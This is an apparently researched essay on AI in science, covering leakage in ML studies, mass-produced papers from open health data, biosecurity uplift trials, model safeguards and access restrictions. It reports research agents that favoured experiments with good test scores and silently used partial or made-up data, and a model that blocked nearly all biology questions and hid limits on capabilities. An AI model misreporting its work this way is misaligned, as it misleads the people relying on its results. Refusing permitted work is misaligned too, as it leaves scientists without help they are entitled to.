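A researcher who doesn't know this picks the 100 measurements that correlate best with the disease. She then tests a classifier by cross-validation, which means hiding one group of patients at a time, training on the rest and predicting who in the hidden group has the disease. The classifier's average error is about 3%.

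With 50 patients, a random measurement typically has a correlation of about 1/√49, or 0.14, with the disease, either positive or negative. But the best 100 of 5,000 are the most extreme 2%, with correlations stronger than about 0.33. On average, each of them separates the sick from the healthy by about 0.8 standard deviations. If she adds all 100 together, reversing those that point the other way, the gap between the groups grows to 100 × 0.8 = 80, while the random variation within each group grows only to √100 = 10. The groups are now eight standard deviations apart, so even a crude classifier can distinguish them. Hiding ten patients at this stage does not help, because their diagnoses have already influenced the choice of measurements.

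The correct procedure uses the same steps in a different order.

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Choose the best 100 measurements using all 50 patients | Split the patients into five groups of ten and hide one group |
| Step 2 | Split the patients into five groups of ten and hide one group | Choose the best 100 measurements using only the other 40 patients |
| Step 3 | Train on 40 patients and predict the hidden ten | Train on those 40 patients and predict the hidden ten |
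| Step 4 | Repeat for each group, keeping the same 100 measurements | Repeat for each group, choosing 100 measurements afresh each time |
| Average error | About 3% | About 50% |

With only 50 patients, a single run of the correct procedure could easily give 43% or 57%, but it would very rarely give 3%.

*Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes real studies that made this mistake with gene data, using fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 predictors. Cross-validation gave error rates close to zero, but the rates were 15–20% higher on samples not used in the analysis. In one dataset, Ambroise and McLachlan got an error rate of zero even after scrambling the labels.

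Scrambling is therefore a good test for leakage, but only if the researcher repeats the whole analysis afterwards. Suppose the ecologist asks an agent to scramble her species counts. If the agent chooses the columns again using the scrambled counts and the model still predicts those counts well, she has found the leak. If the agent keeps the columns it chose earlier, the model will fail on the scrambled counts, as a model without leakage would, and she will wrongly conclude that her original result was sound.

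Even the textbook's advice may be too lenient. It allows researchers to narrow down the measurements before hiding any samples, for example by keeping the 1,000 measurements that vary most, as long as they don't look at the outcome. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) argues that this practice, which leading statisticians considered safe, can also bias the result.

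### Specialists make these errors too

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers from 17 fields in which researchers reported errors in their own field's use of machine learning. All 22 described leakage, which affected 294 studies in total. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, covering 648 affected studies.

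Only 20 of the 41 papers on the list give the number of studies they examined. Those 20 report problems in 560 of 1,014 studies, or 55%. One review of legal research contributed 156 of the 560, and without it the share is 48%. People tend to review fields where they already suspect trouble, so these shares are not error rates for science as a whole. The counts also depend on how strictly one defines a problem. Kapoor and Narayanan's preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), counted all 62 studies in a radiology review as having problems, but the later list counts only 16 of them. But most reviewers read the papers without checking the code, so they will have missed some errors. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the total is a vast underestimate.

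They also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in top political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models did much better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leaks. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had reused a dataset with the same kind of flaw, and one had used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected them, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than logistic regression.

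Most of the studies on the list predate chatbots, and specialists wrote many of them. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leak. Narayanan says he has made such errors several times and will probably do so again. The fair comparison for a beginner who uses an agent is therefore a specialist who sometimes makes these errors. An agent that reliably split data correctly could make a beginner's work more trustworthy than much of what specialists have published.

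Still, specialists could not produce papers very quickly. If half of all analyses have a leak, tripling the number of analyses triples the number of papers with leaks, even if beginners are no more careless than anyone else, but it does not triple the number of people who can find those leaks.

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed "model info sheets", on which researchers answer 21 questions to justify the claim that their model has no leak. The later *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a broader checklist for research that uses machine learning, based on a consensus of 19 researchers from several disciplines. Authors can use it while designing a study, and referees and journals can use it to check the finished study. A checklist helps a beginner because it contains questions she would not have known to ask. But she can tick a box without understanding it, and a referee can verify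 her answers only if she shares code and data that reproduce her results.

### Do agents make these errors, and can they catch them?

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine learning research from idea to finished paper. They invented a task in which a hidden rule sorts strings of coloured shapes into two classes, so that the answers could not be in the systems' training data. To check whether the systems used the test data during training, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. With 20% flipped, a method that did not use the test data should score no more than about 80%, so a much higher score would show that the system had used it.

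Neither system peeked at the test data, but when choosing which experiments to report, both favoured those with good test scores, even when the training or validation results were weak. They also sometimes used only part of the data, or made up new data, without saying so in the paper.

Choosing a model by its test score can mislead even if every experiment is run honestly. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless models for predicting which plots are rich in species, and tests each on 100 plots, half of them species-rich. Each model should get about 50 right, give or take five, but the best of the 20 will get about 59 on average. A paper that reports only the best model will seem to contain a modest discovery.

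Luo and colleagues also had a language model check the resulting papers for four kinds of flaw. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when also given the code and the log of what the system had done. This fits the civil war case, where the errors were invisible in the published text.

An accuracy of 74% is high enough to help decide which papers to examine more closely, but too low to reject papers automatically. Suppose 20 out of 100 papers have a serious flaw, and the checker is right 74% of the time for both sound and flawed papers. It will flag about 15 of the flawed papers and 21 of the 80 sound ones, so most of the papers it flags will be sound.

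Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, and today's would probably do better as both researchers and checkers. But validation was still one of the weakest points of the data-analysis agents in the 2026 tests described earlier. A model that makes an error in an analysis may also miss it when checking, so it seems sensible to have a different model do the checking.

Some checks are much easier to automate. A program can recalculate a *P*-value, look for duplicate rows or compare a submission with earlier papers on the same question. In July 2026, a tool flagged about 250,000 cancer studies for signs linked to paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fake papers, according to Lacsina in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge*. Such a tool looks for signs of mass production, so it could pass an honest paper with a serious leak.

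### Formulaic papers from open health data

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years. Anyone can download the results, and free software packages will fetch and analyse them. This is one of the best resources in medicine for a scientist without a laboratory or a grant.

It also makes papers easy to produce by formula. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues searched for NHANES papers that linked a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition, and found 341 published since 2014 (*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, *PLOS Biology*, 2025).

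| Period | Single-factor papers |
|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | About 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

The main statistical fault was that none of the papers corrected for the tests in the others. If 28 teams each test a meaningless factor at the 5% threshold, the chance that at least one finds a "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%, assuming the tests are independent. A single team testing 28 factors would be expected to correct for this. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, by Thompson, Wright and colleagues, describes the same problem for any dataset that many people reuse.

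Suchak and colleagues applied a correction to 28 papers on depression that had each reported a significant link, and only 13 of the links survived. Another 13 of the 28 papers (46%) had an original *P*-value between 0.02 and 0.05. If all the effects were real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting its effect, only about 15% of significant results would fall in that range, compared with 60% if none were real. The set therefore looks like a mixture of strong associations and chance findings. The correction may be too mild, because it counts only published tests, and the latest survey has more than 700 variables that researchers could have tested.

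Many papers also used only some of the available years. Of 14 papers on one marker of inflammation, ten left out data without needing to. Two of them linked the marker to diabetes, one using 2003–2018 and the other 2017–2020, although data existed for 1999–2020. A researcher can choose from 55 unbroken periods in the ten two-year surveys from 1999 to 2018 alone, and so has many chances to find one with a low *P*-value. Suchak and colleagues could not tell which researchers had deliberately chosen their years this way.

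They also did not measure whether the authors had used AI. The count had already tripled in 2022, from 11 in 2021, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, so software packages and paper mills must explain at least the start of the surge. Richardson and Spick (2025), in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, blame a combination of open data, ready-made workflows, more computing power and generative AI, which is more plausible than blaming chatbots alone.

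*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) identified 411 NHANES papers, published between 2021 and July 2025, that repeated the same question with trivial changes, such as a slightly different age range. The annual number of these papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same measure of diet and lifestyle to kidney disease. The study also showed that a language model could reword published papers well enough to pass a standard plagiarism check.

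Repeating a study can be valuable, but analysing the same people again does not independently confirm the result. It can also draw attention away from better work. Three of the papers reported a link between low vitamin D and depression. A more careful analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after accounting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. The careful analysis had two citations, compared with 30 for the three simpler papers combined.

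### The volume and the load on reviewers

The problem has spread beyond one survey. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 health datasets and found signs of exploitation by paper mills in nine, including NHANES and UK Biobank. Papers using these nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than expected from the earlier trend. The number of these papers rose 4.2-fold in China and 1.9-fold in the rest of the world.

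Not all of the extra papers are bad, and some of the growth may come from honest scientists who can finally analyse the data. That would be the democratisation that optimists hoped for, but we cannot tell it from mass production by counting papers. Both kinds of paper add to the work of reviewers. With two reviewers each, 11,577 papers need about 23,000 reviews, and submissions that journals rejected after review would add to that.

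Journals were already short of reviewers when AI arrived and had little capacity to spare. *Desk Rejection Decisions* reports that papers on public and occupational health have increased by about 7% a year since 2000, excluding a peak during the pandemic. At that rate, the number doubles about every ten years. At one public health journal, the share of scientists who agreed to review fell sharply during the pandemic and has stayed low.

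Bad published papers can have effects beyond the scientific literature. *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that researchers traced nearly 2,000 studies with at least one co-author from a network they suspected of being a paper mill, and that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited these studies.

### How journals responded

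Several publishers have tightened their rules. PLOS now applies common standards for the research question and the age of the data, and asks for a reporting checklist. Ide and Nakayama (2026) write in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based only on NHANES without additional research. Frontiers had published 29% of the redundant papers that Maupin and colleagues found. It says in *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025) that adequate checks for redundant articles did not exist in 2024. The *Journal of Global Health* introduced its own reporting guidelines for open datasets.

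These rules may protect individual journals without reducing the number of weak papers. Maupin and colleagues warn that stricter publishers may have just diverted those papers to other journals.

Suchak and colleagues also want data owners to issue each project an application number that its authors must quote in their papers. Anyone could then compare what a team planned to study with what it published. UK Biobank already requires researchers to apply for access, yet it is among the nine datasets that Spick and colleagues identified. Requiring applications creates a record, but it is evidently not enough on its own.

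Restricting access would also make errors harder to find. Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, argue that open data is one of the best defences against fraud, and a recent case supports them. In August 2026, a journal asked Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, to review a paper based on brain scans that she had published openly four years earlier. She saw that the manuscript described her data wrongly, and the journal rejected it. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) reports that she then found two published papers that shared author names with the manuscript and also claimed to use open brain scans. However, few manuscripts are reviewed by the person who collected the data.

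### Who pays when trust falls

*Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* points out that once a dataset has a bad reputation, everyone who uses it finds it harder to publish. Most of these researchers may have done nothing wrong. Maupin and colleagues classified 12% of the 3,465 papers on the topics they searched as redundant. The other 88% may have had different faults, but a rule that rejects nearly every paper will also reject good work.

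Journals' new policies are hardest on people who have only open data. If a journal demands additional research, a well-funded hospital can add results from its own patients, but a doctor at a small clinic who analysed NHANES in the evenings cannot. Rumi Chunara, a professor at New York University who sometimes uses public data, considers the policies reasonable and says that checklists improve the work but take a lot of time (NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*). A group with several staff can find that time more easily.

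Of the 316 single-factor papers published from 2021 onwards, 292 had a lead institution in China. Overworked editors might start to treat a Chinese address as a warning sign, which would also put honest researchers there at a disadvantage. Editors may similarly rely more on an author's university now that polished prose is a weaker sign of good research.

Journals could ask for evidence that newcomers can produce without a laboratory, such as confirmation of a result in a second open dataset like South Korea's national health survey. If someone tests 700 meaningless variables in NHANES, about 35 will be significant at the 5% level. Only about one of those would also be significant in the same direction in an independent survey. This check would remove most chance findings, but it would not catch a link that has the same misleading cause in both countries, as the one between vitamin D and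 depression might.

Newcomers could also submit the full record of their analysis. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require code and logs for research that AI systems carry out, because their checker did much better when it had both. An AI agent can save every command it runs, including failed attempts, which few human analysts have done. If the journal had a person or a program to read that record, an editor could judge the ecologist's work by how she did it instead of by the name of her college.

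## Deliberate misuse and the cost of guarding against it

Most people who publish unreliable analyses mean no harm. But if a model can give expertise to an honest newcomer, it may also give it to someone who wants to hurt people. The worry is strongest in biology, where much research is dual-use. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

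The worry about misuse is sound only if a lack of knowledge is part of what stops would-be attackers, and models supply that knowledge better than a web search does. At least some attackers must also be able to get the materials and do the laboratory work.

Suppose, for illustration, that one would-be attacker in ten could work out what to do, one in ten could do the laboratory work and one in ten could get the materials. If these chances are independent, one in 1,000 would succeed. A model that gave all of them the knowledge would raise that to one in 100. The other obstacles would still stop 99% of them, but ten times as many would succeed. These probabilities multiply, unlike the times in the speed-up formula, which add up, so removing one obstacle matters even when the others remain. It adds much less danger if one of the others is nearly insurmountable.

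### Models compared with a web search

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The test was of the model alone, and a beginner using it may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, therefore tested people. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, mostly did one longer computing task each, with or without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for the later participants, Claude Opus 4.

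Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants with models also did better than experts without AI help on three of the four tests that the experts had taken, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The 4.16 multiple sounds more alarming than the scores behind it. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with models still got roughly five answers in six wrong. (17 divided by 5 is 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and questions.) But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that people could gain more as they learn to use them.

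The safeguards of the time were also weak. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes from this kind of evidence that AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but says larger studies are needed to confirm this.

### Novices in a real laboratory

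Answering questions at a desk needs no practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial to test whether the advantage carries over to laboratory work. Earlier public studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of 153 novices to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Over eight weeks, each novice had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together simulated the work of making a virus. Their only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use a language model. The models ran without their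 safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know which novices had used the models.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | *P* (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, and the group without them did slightly better. The more impressive-looking result in the last row leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, which can undo some of the benefit of randomisation. The groups lost similar numbers, 13 and 12, so the bias is probably small. A greater problem is that testing several tasks gave the researchers several chances of finding a low *P*-value.

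So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The novices with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and an increase of more than about two and a half times seems unlikely for those models and users.

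In some ways the participants had an easier task than an attacker would. They had a working laboratory with supplies, and they never had to combine the tasks into a single project. But they could not ask another person for help or study at home, as an attacker could.

Experts and professional forecasters had expected a much clearer result, predicting on average that 27% of the novices with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, an outbreak caused by humans would be twice as likely. That doubling would follow if novices accounted for a quarter of the risk, because multiplying their quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged doubles the total. The estimates are opinions,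 but they suggest that the forecasters think most of the danger comes from trained people or accidents.

### Was practical skill the obstacle?

People who found the trial reassuring often explained its result by *tacit knowledge*, the skill gained only by doing the work. This explanation fits the participants' ratings, in which both groups put YouTube, where they could watch someone do lab work, first for helpfulness.

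Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause. Their team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked closely at one task in which participants had to make some choices at a computer before starting the practical work. The original study had recorded 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 finished the task, which suggested that most of them had failed in the practical work.

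The notebooks showed that only 29 had started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. If everyone had started with such a plan, the success rate for the practical part could have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29) instead of 21%. But the 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with a correct plan. Still, bad advice from the models was clearly part of the problem, and advice is improving quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

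Anthropic's best model when the trial began was Opus 4, and the company has since released several stronger generations, so the trial is a poor guide to what current models can do. Someone would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out whether the upper limit of about 2.6 still holds.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience was never a strong defence, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Their argument is an expert judgement based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and it is in some tension with a trial in which only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks. But over half of the group without models grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for people without a teacher.

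Automation could also reduce the need for practical skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a system in Shanghai that turns requests in ordinary language into experiments with DNA. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with the system. It could help a scientist without laboratory staff because it may require less practical skill, which is also why it worries biosecurity researchers.

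### What Anthropic concludes about its own models

In the system card for Mythos 5, the safety document that accompanies its release, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model falls short of the threshold for help with new ones, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already have plenty of resources.

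In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) similarly said that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else. A company has mixed motives for making such a statement, since it justifies restrictions that annoy customers but also advertises a powerful model. Most outsiders cannot check the claim, because they cannot use the model with its safeguards off.

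The company's conclusion does not contradict the laboratory trial, because it concerns newer models and possibly much more skilled users. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. If models complement existing skill, trials with novices will miss the people who gain most.

One report of actual use also suggests that misuse may come from trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research with possible weapons applications. Anthropic blocked them voluntarily. Gounder, a doctor, argues that the cases exposed gaps in American rules on AI, DNA orders and risky research. The cases are a reason to doubt that a scientific post proves good intentions, but five cases from one company cannot show how common misuse is, and dual-use research often has a legitimate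 purpose.

### Leaving hazardous data out

Developers can leave hazardous material out of a model's training data. This protects against misuse even if someone copies the model or its owner releases it openly, since nobody can simply switch the protection off. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the most sensitive biological training data, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

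Excluding a subject hinders the scientists who study it, as happened when the AlphaFold database left out viral proteins. A rich laboratory could make its own predictions, but a group studying Lassa virus in West Africa, where the virus causes deadly outbreaks, might not have had a suitable computer. Some of the most tightly controlled pathogens are local health problems in countries with little money for research.

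*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern (2026)* therefore proposes restricting only the riskiest data. Qualified researchers could still work with these data inside government-funded secure computing environments, which would log their activity and check results for hazardous content before releasing them. Someone would still have to decide which researchers qualify.

Few specialised tools have any protection against misuse, and strict rules for chatbots do not change that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about 14% of the highest-performing tools were both.

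### Refusing requests

A company that runs its own model can also make it refuse some requests. Anthropic uses smaller AI systems to check what users ask and what the model produces. If they find a restricted biology task, Fable 5 passes the request to a weaker model. This protects against malicious users who need the stronger model's help, but it also denies that help to honest scientists, who may ask the same questions.

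Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The ecologist might have lost access to the model for asking about plant species. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, calls the range of blocked questions sometimes comically broad. Anthropic said the decision was the quickest way to give everyone else the model, and that waiting for better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

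According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions in Anthropic's early data had no such interruption. That figure is weak evidence of how often biologists were interrupted. If 4% of sessions were about biology and the filter interrupted all of them and no others, 96% of sessions would still be uninterrupted.

The August update cut interruptions for biology by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly by letting through questions about health and education. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and the company admitted that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Biologists and chemists with free accounts can use only the Opus models, as Anthropic told them when it opened the 10,000 seats. That can be a handicap, because Fable 5.2 scored far higher than Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science.

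Even better filters will still block some honest researchers. If 100,000 biologists and ten attackers use a model, a filter that stops 99% of the attackers but only 1% of the biologists will block about ten attackers and 1,000 biologists. In practice it would probably do worse, since attackers can describe their work as ordinary research. To do better, a company needs to know something about the person asking.

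### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the technology as fundamental to biotechnology but open to accidental or deliberate misuse. Suppliers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks protect the step between a plan and a physical experiment, regardless of which model, if any, the customer used.

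Screening requires some time and paperwork from legitimate scientists, particularly those who work on controlled organisms or at an institution the supplier has never heard of. It requires nothing from people who only analyse data, so it conflicts less with wider access to analysis than the other safeguards do.

The rules are still incomplete. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review of governance, finds no binding system for verifying either DNA synthesis or access to models. The United States has a national screening policy, and the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) advises research organisations to work out how the policy will affect them before its procurement deadlines.

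### Who qualifies for managed access

Managed access lets companies offer restricted capabilities to people they have vetted. *BioTIER (2026)*, which tests whether models refuse the right biology questions, recommends three levels of access. Everyone could get harmless content, and verified scientists with institutional oversight could also get an intermediate category. Developers would remove the most hazardous category from training and have models refuse it to nearly everyone. Some controlled pathogens would stay off limits even to verified scientists. The paper says that neighbouring fields have systems for verifying users through their institutions, but that nobody has deployed them systematically for AI and biosecurity.

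For now, each company sets its own conditions for access. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, in April 2026. *OpenAI is launching a specialized AI model for drug discovery* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the model was at first open only to qualified business customers in the United States, and that OpenAI was working with Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, among others. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research, working to improve human health and maintaining strong security. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI later offered the model free to selected developers and government partners working on defences against pandemics.

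Organisations that want fewer restrictions on OpenAI's ordinary models can apply through its form *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The form also asks whether the organisation has procedures for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who monitors the access. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also compensate OpenAI for third-party claims arising from use that breaches the terms, unless it is a public body legally barred from agreeing to this.

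OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work. This separate scheme is open to select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI.

Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains that Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. In August the company was working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology.

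Each of OpenAI's conditions for its ordinary models is reasonable by itself, and none excludes poor countries by name. But a large American university has a compliance office, a security team and lawyers who can assess the promise of compensation, while a virologist at a small public university in Nigeria may have none of these. She could be as trustworthy as her American colleague and still be unable to complete the form. An independent researcher has no institution to apply for her. Vetting by institution therefore gives the extra help first to people who already have the most colleagues to ask.

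It may also be weaker protection than it appears, because scientists were behind the five cases Anthropic reported. OpenAI's questions about insiders suggest that the company shares this concern. A well-known employer makes a person easier to identify and hold responsible, but is little evidence of her intentions.

Companies could judge the project instead of the applicant's affiliation. When Anthropic invited applications for grants to study rare diseases, it said that projects likely to trigger its biology filters might be eligible for exemptions. A reviewer can then ask whether the work makes sense and needs the restricted capability. This takes more staff time per applicant, so it may be hard to offer to tens of thousands of scientists. A trusted local body, such as a national academy of sciences, could do some of the checking for applicants an American company can't easily assess.

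### How much to restrict

The best argument for restriction is that one successful attack could do more harm than years of faster research could offset. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, and a safeguard lowers the annual chance of one by 1 in 10,000. The safeguard is then worth $1 billion a year, which could justify hindering many biologists' work. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in a million, it is worth $10 million a year, and the lost research could easily be worth more. Existing studies are not enough to establish which case is closer to the truth. Supporters of restriction can also point out that Anthropic's assessment of its models has become more worrying with newer releases, and that a company can loosen a filter later but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

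The only large laboratory trial mostly supports the case for openness. It found no significant increase in completed work, even with the safety filters off. Supporters can also point to AlphaFold, which helped biologists at non-elite universities partly because nobody had to apply to use it. Restrictions may slow work on vaccines and treatments too, since these need much of the same knowledge as an attack. But AI's benefit to this work is also partly a forecast. Axios reported in April that no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had got through the last stage of clinical trials.

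The evidence supports narrow restrictions better than broad ones. Blocking a small set of hazardous tasks doesn't affect most scientists, while blocking nearly all of biology, as Anthropic briefly did, was certain to obstruct a lot of legitimate research in order to reduce a risk that nobody has measured well. A fair vetting system would do the most good in virology and toxicology, where the danger is greatest but scientists also have legitimate needs.

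Open-weight models limit what these safeguards can achieve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that the decision to release a model openly determines whether anyone can enforce later safeguards, and that European rules partly exempt openly released models. A company's refusals protect the public only while its model is clearly better than any that people can download. Once downloadable models catch up, refusals would mainly inconvenience scientists who obey the rules, but DNA suppliers could still check every order.

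## What happens when a few companies control the best models

A company controls who can work with its models by vetting users for safety, setting the price and terms of use, and choosing which countries to sell to. It can also change a model, withdraw it or never release it. In *The Human Guarantee*, an open letter from early-career geoscientists, Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) warn that science could come to depend on companies whose priorities generally differ from those of researchers. How much this matters depends largely on whether scientists can get models elsewhere.

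### Prices, withdrawals and retired models

Price is the weakest form of control as long as several companies compete. A laboratory that upgraded from GPT-5.6 Sol, at its promotional price, to GPT-6 Astra could buy only 40% as many tokens with the same grant. But it could instead have chosen a cheaper OpenAI model or switched to Anthropic.

A sudden withdrawal is harder to plan for. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday it had switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide because the US government had ordered it to suspend access. Anthropic disputed the severity of the reported security problem behind the order. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that developers testing Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud service lost access before independent test results were ready. Fable 5 later came back, but anyone who had started an analysis with it that week had to wait or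 finish with a different model.

Companies also retire old models when newer ones replace them. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early model for writing code (the company has since reused the name). Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out at the time that about a hundred academic papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers keep using it.

When a company retires a model, studies that used it become hard to repeat, even if the replacement is better. Suppose a study used a model to sort 10,000 abstracts into two groups, and the model agreed with human readers on 90% of them. If its replacement agrees with the readers on 92%, the two models could still disagree with each other on anything from 2% to 18% of the abstracts. If the study's conclusion rested on a difference of five percentage points and a second team failed to find it with the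 new model, nobody could easily tell whether the first team had made a mistake or the new model had sorted the abstracts differently. Publishing all the old model's answers would let others recheck the later steps, but not the sorting itself.

A company cannot retire a downloaded model in this way, but the model may still give different results on different chips. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran AlphaFold 3 on different chips with the same parameters, inputs and random seed. Moving between two generations of Google's AI chips changed the top-ranked prediction in 18.0% of 300 cases, apparently because tiny rounding differences swapped the order of candidates with nearly equal scores.

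The predicted structures themselves barely changed. Changing the chip switched the predicted position of a small molecule between correct and incorrect in less than 4% of cases, compared with about 10% for a new random seed. Pazienza also found higher-precision numerical settings that made the chips' results match on nearly every prediction. He could measure and reduce the problem because he had the model's parameters, whereas a scientist who gets a different answer from a hosted chatbot usually can't find out why.

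### Hidden limits and excluded countries

Terms of use can restrict research on AI itself. *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) describes critics' objections to undisclosed limits on the model's capabilities for AI researchers and developers. A hidden limit does more damage to a study than an open refusal, because a researcher who gets a refusal can record it and try another model, while one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may report it as the best the model can do.

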